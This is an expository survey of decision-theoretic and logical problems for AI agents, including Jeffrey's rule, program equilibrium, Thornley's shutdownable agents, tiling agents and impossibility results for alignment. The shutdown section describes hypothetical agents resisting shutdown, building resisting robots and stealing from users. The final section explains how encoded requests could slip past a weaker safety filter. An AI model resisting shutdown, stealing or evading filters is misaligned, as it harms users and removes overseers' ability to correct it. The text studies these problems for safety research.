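Suppose P(A | B) is 0.8 and P(A | not-B) is 0.2. If the glance raises the probability of B to 0.7, the new probability of A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If she turns on the light and becomes certain that the chair is green, the second term becomes zero and the probability of A is 0.8, exactly the value Bayes' rule gives.

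Jeffrey's rule keeps one classical assumption, rigidity, which says that learning about B doesn't change probabilities conditional on B. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bayesian conditioning is appropriate when an agent becomes certain of something and rigidity holds, and Jeffrey denied that these conditions hold in general. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) studies cases where rigidity fails because the agent also learns something about how a claim came to be true. For example, a glance that convinces a woman that a chair is green may also suggest that the green is paint and not fabric. If her grandmother painted all her own furniture, the probability that the chair was her grandmother's, given that it is green, should go up.

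Jeffrey's rule has the drawback that the final probabilities can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. This never happens with Bayesian conditioning, where the evidence is certain. Suppose A and B both start at 0.5, with the same conditional probabilities as before. If a glance moves B to 0.7 and a later clue moves A to 0.7, B ends at about 0.74, because the clue about A raises it further. If the clue comes first, B ends at 0.7 and A at about 0.74.

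The difference arises because the first update has already moved A to 0.62, so it takes less evidence to bring it to 0.7. Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence removes the problem by recording how strongly each observation favours a claim rather than the resulting probability. If the glance favours B by 7 to 3 and the clue favours A by 7 to 3, both claims end at about 0.79 in either order.

A defender of Bayes can reply that the agent should have conditioned on a different claim. Let E be "the chair looked greenish to me", and suppose E has probability 0.7 if the chair is green and 0.3 if it isn't. Conditioning on E raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.7. If E is relevant to A only through B, it also moves the probability of A to 0.62, as Jeffrey's rule does. So for a chair in a dim room, the main advantage of Jeffrey's rule is that the agent doesn't have to list in advance every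 way a chair can look.

Abram Demski argued in 2020 that the case against strict conditioning is much stronger for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. Such an agent can change its probabilities by thinking longer, without observing anything. In a logical inductor, the market in mathematical claims described earlier, the new prices are those at which the demands of all the traders balance. Unless a probability rises from zero, one can describe the change afterwards as an update on some evidence E. But the agent had no earlier opinion about how likely E was under each hypothesis, so Bayes' rule is consistent with the change but doesn't determine it.

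Demski also argues that conditioning doesn't guarantee that an agent will settle on an opinion unless its prior has a grain of truth. To have one, the prior would have to cover the agent's camera, its memory and everything that might corrupt them. Suppose an agent's only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 40 percent or 60 percent of the time, with equal initial weight, and the coin is actually fair. The agent gives the 60 percent hypothesis a probability of about 0.98 whenever heads lead by ten, and about 0.02 whenever tails lead by ten. With a fair coin, both will happen again and again.

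One reader objected that this requires two hypotheses that are exactly equally wrong, and that the slightest bias in the coin would eventually settle the matter. Demski replied that an adversary could keep such an agent's beliefs oscillating by choosing what to show it, and that in mathematics even ordinary evidence has this effect. Logical inductors avoid this oscillation because all their prices converge.

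An agent that gives up conditioning as a universal rule still faces limits on how it may change its mind. If it prices A at 50 cents today but expects its own price to average 60 cents tomorrow, it can expect to lose money to a trader who buys A from it now and sells it back later. So its present probabilities should equal the average of the ones it expects to have. Demski would apply this only to changes that come from a process the agent trusts, which excludes a cosmic ray striking its memory, but he admits that this restriction is his interpretation and doesn't follow from the axioms. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that Jeffrey's view can meet a related worry, that it leaves decision theory without any authority over how people should choose.

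Jeffrey's rule is a principled departure, though the gain is modest when someone can list the possible observations beforehand. Demski's wider view could offer more, but it recovers the classical result less fully, because logical inductors become coherent only in the limit. He also said he didn't know how to motivate the view except through logical uncertainty.

### Programs that read each other

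In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. The argument assumes that neither player's action can depend on the other's choice. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) drops this assumption for players who act through software. Each player submits a program, which can read the others' text before it picks an action.

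With the payoffs used earlier, players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both players get 2. A player who submits any other program will face a defector and get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

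If no program can read another's text, each program amounts to a fixed probability of cooperating, which is a mixed strategy, and the game is again the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz keeps Nash's definition of equilibrium, since a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The gain from letting programs read each other is easy to see because it appears in the original game's payoffs.

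Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect in this dilemma because each holds the other's behaviour fixed when it considers a different action. But a player who submits a different program to Tennenholtz's computer changes what the other program does.

The departure allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of mixed strategies produces it and each player gets at least its threat point, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as possible. In the dilemma, the threat point is 1 for each player. So in one program equilibrium the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 60 percent of the time, which gives them 1.2 and 2.4. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. Because the theory allows all of these outcomes, it provides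 little basis for predicting which one will occur.

Exact matching is also fragile. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the texts differ and both programs defect. Two people who want to cooperate but write their programs separately will almost certainly fail.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the programs use proofs instead of matching. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates, and otherwise defects. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a theorem of Martin Löb's implies that both cooperate. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperate itself, making S true. The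 system can prove this implication, so it proves S, and both programs cooperate even if their texts differ completely. As long as the system proves only truths, such a program never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can exploit it.

Searching for proofs takes a lot of computation, and *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability ε at every level. If ε is 0.05, the chain runs for about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so the two always cooperate. An opponent that always defects averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

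*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends this approach to a much wider range of equilibria. But simulation can't reproduce everything that exact matching achieves unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

All of these results require that the program a player shows is the one that runs. If a player can secretly replace its program after the other has read it, the classical assumption holds again, and so does the argument for defecting.

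### Agents that can't rank every option

Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option is enough to break indifference, so someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a dollar. But someone who has no preference between two careers may still have none after one of them offers an extra $1,000 a year. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap, and an agent with at least one such gap has incomplete preferences.

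Representing preferences that leave some lotteries unranked takes a set of utility functions rather than a single one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok show in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that if an agent satisfies the other standard axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If we restore completeness, all the functions must rank lotteries the same way, so a single function is enough and we recover ordinary expected utility.

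Thornley wants to use gaps in agents' preferences to build agents that don't resist being turned off. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it makes six paperclips to an equally long run in which it makes five. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be indifferent between a given short run and both of these long ones. It must prefer either the longer or the shorter run in at least one case, which gives it a reason to delay or hasten its shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates Thornley's 2024 theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent with such a preference will reliably try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button.

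Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. He argues that a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so its real choices are between lotteries over the same possible lengths. He adds a principle, which he calls neutrality, that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if a shop spins a wheel to choose the flavour of a free ice cream, a customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

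In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| Action | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length and allows shutdown, because doing so gives one more paperclip at either length.

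If the length is known, the classical result holds exactly, because Thornley keeps all the usual axioms for lotteries over runs of one length. When it is uncertain, Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent calculates its expected utility for each possible length and adds these up, ignoring how likely each length is. The rule ranks any two lotteries with the same finite set of possible lengths, so the agent's preferences among them are complete, but the agent still doesn't maximise expected utility.

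Neutral agents also violate the independence axiom, as Thornley acknowledges. Suppose a long run has a probability of 0.2 under lottery X and 0.8 under lottery Y. Both lotteries give 1 if the run is short. If it is long, X gives 6 and Y gives 5, so the agent prefers X. Now mix each lottery half and half with a certain long run that gives 1. X's average over long runs falls to (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6 ≈ 1.8, while Y's falls only to (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9 ≈ 2.8, so the agent now prefers the mixture with Y. The proposal therefore departs from both completeness and independence, and restoring completeness alone doesn't restore expected utility.

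### Money pumps and other costs

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent with them can accept a sequence of trades that leaves it worse off, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent expects a short run with two paperclips. Someone offers to swap this for a long run, and then to swap the long run for a short run with one paperclip. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both, even though it prefers a short run with two paperclips to a short run with one. If it decides each trade by a coin toss, it will accept both a quarter of the time.

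Thornley replies that the agent can choose resolutely, refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. If it has traded away the short run with two paperclips, it will turn down the short run with one. This protects the agent as long as it remembers its earlier choices. Thornley can also point out that in practice the agent will choose between lotteries with the same possible lengths, and its preferences between those have no gaps.

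But the agent's preferences over those lotteries do violate independence, and there are money pumps for that too. Thornley worries that the threat of such losses could lead an agent to rewrite its preferences so that it does resist shutdown. He expects this to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and thinks an agent that tried it would choose the method that takes the fewest, which people would probably notice.

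A related problem is that a neutral agent may arrange in advance for resistance that it would later reject. In another of Thornley's examples, a coin toss determines whether the agent could earn $3 more by staying on. Before the toss, building a robot that would resist shutdown in the favourable case raises the agent's expected total for a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.3 and leaves its total for an early shutdown unchanged, so the agent builds the robot if doing so is free. If the agent has to wait until after the toss, it doesn't resist, because resisting costs something whether shutdown is early or late. Thornley argues that building such robots would also be costly, so a neutral agent would usually have little reason to do it.

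Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It has a 99 percent chance of staying on and earning another $100 if it acts honestly, but only a 1 percent chance if it steals. The agent steals because theft brings in an extra dollar whether or not it stays on, and the user's expected gain falls from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can turn the agent off and retrain it to care about theft, which they couldn't do if it resisted being turned off.

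Thorstad calls losses like this a safety tax. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, overlooking that paying would keep him out of jail. Thornley replies to similar cases that such reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one of the two outcomes, and his agents have no preference between lengths. This answers the charge that the agent is inconsistent, but it doesn't help the agent's user, who may well want it to run for longer.

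Thorstad describes early experiments in which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards shutdownable agents*, 2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs almost evenly, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. But suppose an agent could collect at most one coin in a short run and nine in a long one. An ideal agent of this kind would choose each length equally often and average five coins, while an ordinary agent would press the button and get nine. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness would give both agents a perfect score, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They recognise that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

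Thorstad also questions whether the classical assumption of complete preferences causes the trouble. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent with complete preferences might behave similarly, since a request to shut down is evidence that something terrible will happen if it continues. This may be right for an agent that cares about what people want, in which case giving up completeness gains little. But the argument doesn't apply to the agent in the table, which cares only about paperclips, and Thornley designed his proposal for agents whose goals have turned out wrong. How much the departure gains therefore depends on how likely such agents are, which neither Thornley's theorems nor Thorstad's criticism can establish.

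### Can any failure pass as a departure?

A sceptic could object that whenever a new formalism gives a bad answer, its defenders can find a classical assumption that the problem violates and call the answer a departure. The bad rule for credal sets from the previous section shows that this danger is real. The rule does as well as maxmin on the first two questions and fails only when we ask what it gains, because an agent following it would pay more for a ticket than the ticket could ever return.

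So whether a departure is justified depends largely on what it gains, judged by a standard that doesn't come from the new formalism. Program equilibrium meets this requirement because players get higher payoffs, as the original game defines them. In other cases, the standard is disputed. An FDT agent usually leaves Newcomb's problem richer than a CDT agent, but defenders of CDT deny that this makes the FDT agent's choice rational.

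A justified departure must also occur where the classical result's assumptions fail. AIXI's weak error bound for predicting sequences doesn't meet this condition. The much better bound for Solomonoff's predictor assumes an environment that the agent can't affect, and that assumption still holds when AIXI is only predicting a sequence, so the weaker bound is a drawback of AIXI's generality rather than a principled departure. An infra-Bayesian agent's dependence on branches it didn't observe does meet the condition, because it disappears whenever a single distribution describes the agent's beliefs.

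These checks rule out some poor justifications for a departure, but they don't show which of two departures is better when both pass. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses the shutdown problem by giving up a different axiom, continuity. This axiom says that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should give up B for a chance at A if the risk of getting C instead is small enough. The proposed agent ranks options first by whether it obeys shutdown commands, and considers its other tasks only to break ties. If no available action affects obedience, all options tie on that criterion and the agent maximises expected utility as usual.

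This agent would never disobey in order to run longer, but it would abandon any task, however valuable, to make obedience a billionth more likely. Thornley's agent would finish the task, but it might steal along the way.

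## What can impossibility theorems tell us about a new formalism?

To justify departing from classical theory, a theorist has to name the classical assumption that fails. Impossibility theorems help with this because each one lists several conditions and proves that nothing can meet them all.

For example, no lossless compression program can shorten every file. There are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to shrink to the same one, and the program couldn't tell which of them to restore. If a program is said to shorten every file, either it doesn't work or the description is wrong. Most users accept that zip programs make some files slightly longer and that JPEG discards detail from photographs.

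A consistent theory of agents can't violate an impossibility theorem, so comparing the two mainly tests the informal description that comes with the mathematics. To run the test, we list the theorem's premises, look for one that the formalism's definitions don't meet, and ask whether the agent can do its job without that premise. If the definitions meet every premise, the formalism is empty because no object satisfies its definitions. If nobody can tell which premise fails, the definitions are too vague to support the description.

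### A language that describes its own truth

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own truth. Suppose it had a predicate True that held of a sentence exactly when the sentence was true. Sentences in such a language can refer to themselves, so one can write a sentence L that means "L is not true". Then L is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the language can express arithmetic, that the predicate belongs to the same language, that every sentence is either true or false, and that the predicate is correct for every sentence.

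MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) includes an extract in which Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász discuss the standard responses. The most popular is to define truth for a language only in a richer meta-language, which gives up the second premise. An agent that did this could never describe all of its own reasoning in the language it reasons in. Another response gives up the third premise by letting sentences like L be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because the language then has no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many ordinary properties become undefined along with the paradoxes.

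"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" replaces truth with probability. It adds a symbol P to the language for the agent's own probabilities, and whenever P(S) lies strictly between a and b, the agent must be certain that it does. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3.

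An agent that knew P(G) was exactly 0.3 would again be certain that G is false. But the rule only requires the agent to be certain that P(G) is within ε of 0.3, for every positive ε, and the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to P(G) being slightly below 0.3. Christiano and his co-authors show that some assignment of probabilities follows the rule for all sentences at once. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that reflective oracles exist.

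They therefore give up the premise that the predicate is exactly right. This usually causes few problems, just as programmers rarely rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. However, the agent is certain that P(G) is above 0.3 − 1/n for each whole number n, but assigns a probability of only 0.7 to the claim that this holds for all n, because that claim is equivalent to G being false.

Small errors also matter when the agent divides one probability by another. Suppose the agent is certain that it won't take some action. It then knows only that its probability of taking the action is smaller than any ε. The conditional probability of a good outcome given the action is a ratio of two such numbers, so the agent's estimate of it could be anything. This is a problem for decision theories that compare actions by conditional probabilities. The existence proof also provides no way to compute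 P.

*How to express self-referential probability* instead extends the approach that leaves some sentences undefined. For a sentence like G, the theory may establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive, which would not be enough for an agent that has to bet on the sentence.

### Approving a successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a related problem for agents that build other agents. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one at a time, because it wants the successor to find actions that the agent couldn't find itself. So it tries to argue in general terms that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action is safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the action will therefore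 be safe.

T can't provide the second step. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only when it can prove directly that the action is safe. The agent also can't use a system with an axiom that everything the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem applied to the sentence 0 = 1, such a system would prove that 0 = 1, and therefore that any action was safe.

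The obstacle depends on four premises: the agent acts only on proofs, its successor uses the same formal system, the system follows classical logic, and the agent must approve the successor's whole way of reasoning. Theorists have tried dropping each one.

The agent can use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T with an added axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ with the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. But the fifth successor uses T itself and can't approve a successor that also uses T. This might be acceptable for a system that people replace once a year, but not for one that rewrites itself every day.

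An agent could also act on high probabilities instead of proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors learn to trust their own future beliefs without paradoxes of self-reference. But this result holds only in the limit, and an agent has to decide whether to build its successor at a particular time. Christiano and his co-authors hoped their probability predicate would also help, but they had not yet shown how to build a self-modifying agent with it.

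*Tiling Agents* considers changing the logic. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every other sentence, which may block the usual route from Löb's theorem to disaster. The agent might then find that "this action is safe" is both true and false. One reader doubted that it would be easy to define what the agent should do in that case. The author thought it might work to act only on sentences that are true and not also false, but called the solutions very preliminary.

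A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on this problem, suggested assuming that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. The system then never has to approve a replacement for the fixed part. This assumption leaves out AIs that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. The reader acknowledged that the full problem matters for those AIs, but hoped that the assumption would make useful properties of less ambitious systems easier to prove.

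### Beliefs about arithmetic

Suppose someone proposes a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that becomes coherent in the limit and becomes certain of every true generalisation whose instances a computer can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is such a generalisation if it is true. Logicians call generalisations with checkable instances, whether true or false, Π₁ claims. A Π₂ claim has the form "for every n there is an m such that…", where a computer can check whether a given m works for a given n. For example, the twin prime conjecture is the claim that for every n there is a prime m above n such that m + 2 is also prime.

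The proposed method would be badly wrong about some Π₂ claims, even though it sounds reasonable. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that any such method gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ claims.

A short argument shows why. Let P_m(S) be the probability of S on day m, and let S be the claim "for every day n, there is a later day m on which P_m(S) is below 0.01". Suppose S is false. Then there is a day N after which P_m(S) is always at least 0.01. The claim that P_m(S) is at least 0.01 on every day m after N is true and Π₁, so the method becomes certain of it. But this claim implies that S is false, so by coherence P_m(S) goes to 0, which is a contradiction. S is therefore true, so P_m(S) falls below 0.01 infinitely often. Since P_m(S) converges, its limit is at most 0.01. The same argument works for any smaller positive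 threshold.

Logical induction is computable and coherent in the limit, so it cannot become certain of every true Π₁ claim. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some of these claims have no proof, and their prices settle below $1 even though a logical inductor becomes certain of each instance. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a virtue, because they think a good reasoner should not hold extreme mathematical beliefs without a basis in proof. The loss seems tolerable when the price settles near $1, since an agent that gives a true generalisation a probability of 0.98 can usually act much as if it were certain, but a price below $1 need not be that high.

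The computability premise also rules out some proposals. Garrabrant and colleagues, citing Sawin and Demski, point out that a method Hutter and others published in 2013 has no computable approximation. A reader of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* used the same result to test a condition called uniform coherence. The condition implied certainty about all true Π₁ claims, so any computable method that met it would have to disbelieve some true Π₂ claims. The reader concluded that uniform coherence was probably not quite the right condition.

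*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines an older framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which a reasoner is certain of every arithmetical truth. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define such a reasoner's prior probabilities, because the formula for "has probability 1" would define truth. One can avoid this problem by requiring a definition only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, which determine all the others. But the definable part of the prior then covers no arithmetical sentences, even though arithmetic was included so that the prior could cover more complex hypotheses.

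In other cases, the premise that fails concerns how the agent learns. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a computable, coherent reasoner that updates on facts about what is provable. Suppose the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if A is true, B is equally likely to be true or false. Learning that A implies B eliminates half of the cases in which A is true and none of the others, so the odds on A fall from 1:1 to 1:2. After ten such implications, the odds are 1:1,024. Someone who tells the reasoner only true things can therefore lower its probability for A as far as they like by choosing which theorems to mention.

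*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a reasoner that can't be manipulated this way. The reasoner assumes that nature announces sentences at random, and it updates on each announcement. Any still undecided sentence could be announced next, so its probability never falls below a fixed minimum. The disadvantage is that the reasoner expects nature to decide every sentence eventually, even though some can be neither proved nor refuted.

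Impossibility theorems can also support a particular norm. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* uses one to argue that countable additivity is the right norm for bounded agents. Countable additivity requires that, for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Some philosophers require this only for finitely many events, which allows a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, where each ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. The paper proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no computable probability measure is merely finitely additive.

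This argument also needs the premise that a bounded agent's beliefs should form a computable measure on such a space. For beliefs about arithmetic, the corresponding norm would require an agent that is certain of every instance of a generalisation to be certain of the generalisation too. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can do this, because it would then be certain of every true Π₁ and Π₂ claim.

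### Players who learn to predict each other

Nachbar's 1997 theorem concerns Bayesian players in repeated games. Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, where Ann wins when the coins match and Bob wins when they differ. Suppose also that a set of strategies has three properties: each player can learn to predict any strategy in the set, the set contains the players' best responses to their beliefs, and for every strategy in the set, the set also contains one that beats it in every round.

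These properties conflict if Ann's best response always gives a definite action. Bob can then use the strategy that beats it, and Ann loses every round. But Bob's strategy is in the set, so Ann learns to predict it and should start winning. The third property is hard to avoid when the set contains all computable strategies, because a program can beat another by running it and doing the opposite.

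The grain-of-truth construction gives up the third property. Ann relies on a reflective oracle, which may randomise when her two actions are equally good. If Bob runs her program, he gets a separate random answer, and when heads and tails are equally likely, playing the opposite of that answer wins only half the time. Ann could defeat her own strategy by always choosing heads in an exact tie, but the oracle gives her no reliable way to detect one. So although she always has a deterministic best response, it need not be in the set.

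Foster and Young's 2001 theorem concerns players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose the winner of each round of matching pennies gets $1, and Ann also gets a private bonus of b dollars whenever she shows heads, where b is a random number between 0 and 0.01. If she expects Bob to show heads with probability q, heads is worth q + b to her and tails is worth 1 − q, so she is indifferent only if q = (1 − b)/2. Her predictions depend on the history of play and not on b, and there are only countably many finite histories, so the probability that she is ever indifferent is zero.

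If Bob has a similar bonus and both care only about the current round, both always choose a definite action. If each came to predict the other's next action almost perfectly, Ann would match Bob's action and Bob would avoid matching hers, which can't both happen. So at least one of them must keep making bad predictions.

This doesn't contradict the grain-of-truth construction, because players there choose strategies from a countable list of programs. A program on the list can contain a bonus of 0.005, but if a number is drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one no program on the list can compute it. A player whose strategy depends on all the digits of such a number is therefore not on the list, and the other player has no grain of truth. Payoffs on a digital computer have only finitely many digits, so the premise of a continuous bonus is strictly false there. But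 if the bonus has forty random digits, a prior that favours short programs gives its exact value very little weight, and the players might take a very long time to learn to predict each other.

### Inferring what people want

Some proposals for aligning AI depend on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function R describes what the person wants. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. An explanation of the behaviour is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

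Suppose a woman eats a slice of cake every evening. She may be perfectly rational and want the cake, or she may hate cake and reliably do whatever she hates most. She may want nothing and act from habit, or she may want to be healthy but lack willpower. Each explanation can predict exactly what she will do in every situation, so observing her for longer can't distinguish between them. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward function and produces that behaviour.

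A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that if an AI knows nothing about the true reward function, then for any policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. For example, suppose the AI has two actions, each with a reward anywhere from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the AI takes an action worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If the AI chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected regret can still be 1, and no other way of choosing guarantees less.

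The usual way to choose among many hypotheses is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any explanation determines the behaviour, and a short additional program can turn that behaviour into an empty explanation, such as a planner that ignores its reward function. Empty explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short program, so every explanation has an opposite of similar length. The explanation that the woman wants to be healthy but has a weak will is about as long as one in which she wants to be unhealthy.

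The sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle which behaviour counts as biased, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. If these details make it 1,000 bits longer than an empty explanation, a prior like Solomonoff's makes the empty one 2^1000 times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they state this only as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

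The result about opposite rewards does not rule out a simplicity prior that strongly favours the true reward function over its opposite. Two explanations count as similar in length if they differ by no more than some constant, but a difference of 10 bits makes the shorter one 1,024 times as probable under such a prior. Depending on the programming language, the prior could instead favour the opposite reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal theorem is false in some contrived languages.

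The argument assumes that behaviour is the only evidence and that simplicity is the only reason to prefer one explanation to another. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend giving up the second premise by adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. People routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. But a wrong assumption can make an AI confident in a disastrous decision.

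Jeon and colleagues' model of human feedback contains one of these assumptions. In their formula, only the product of the reward r and the reliability β matters, so changing the signs of both leaves every probability the same. We can distinguish what people want from its opposite only by assuming, as the model does, that β is positive. The assumption is reasonable, but no amount of data from the model could confirm it. A method presented as learning human values from behaviour alone must therefore rely on an unstated assumption.

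### Combining many people's preferences

Even if an AI could infer each person's preferences, it would still have to combine them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all four of these conditions. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings, rank one option above another if everyone does, rank any two options based only on how people rank those two, and not let one person's preferences always prevail.

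Suppose three people rank an AI system's answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. A reward model, which gives each answer a single score, can't reproduce these majorities, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A also scores higher than C.

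One alternative is to give an answer a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C, A would beat B by 3 to 2. This rule violates Arrow's third condition, so whoever decides which answers to show the raters can change the winner by adding an answer that has no chance of winning.

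Asking for numerical ratings drops the easily overlooked premise that the rule uses only rankings. If the first rater prefers A by 9 points and the others each prefer B by 1 point, A has the highest total. But adding the ratings assumes that a point means the same for every rater, and it gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites Qiu (2025) as showing that no aggregation method meets a set of natural fairness and independence conditions under realistic constraints on learning. Developers can still train AI on feedback from many people, but a developer who claims that a system reflects what people collectively want should specify which condition the system gives up. For example, an AI company could say that it allows the choice of comparisons to affect the result, then let outsiders inspect how it chooses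 them.

### Impossibility results for today's AI systems

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* is mainly about how companies currently make language models safe. Its first premise is that safety training preserves support, which means that every response that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. Its second premise is that the filters that check users' requests and the model's responses have limited computing power.

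The first premise is realistic for at least one standard kind of fine-tuning. In its ideal form, this method multiplies the probability of each response by a positive factor that depends on its reward. If a dangerous response has a probability of 0.001 and the factor is e^−10, its probability falls to about 0.00000005. Someone who asked 100 million times would still expect to get it about five times. A developer who needs a stronger guarantee can give up the premise by blocking certain responses completely, if a program can recognise them.

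The second premise matters most when the filter has much less computing power than the model. A user could then encode a dangerous request so that the model can decode it but the filter can't. Using a filter as powerful as the model would remove this particular weakness, but it might double the computation needed for each answer.

Other papers draw much broader conclusions. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* identifies features of real systems that developers could change, but *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims to leave "no computational escape routes" for any approach to AI safety. It argues that universal approximators, which can approximate any function in some very broad class, can't be safe. It also argues that AI safety via debate and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles,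 both require universal approximators.

The second of these premises is doubtful. A model that follows a particular constitution only has to compute one suitable function, not approximate every function. Even if a family of networks can approximate any function, including dangerous ones, not every network in the family has to be dangerous. Debate doesn't obviously need universal approximation either. Its theorems assume debaters who can solve certain classes of problems, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a newer protocol for debaters with limited computing power.

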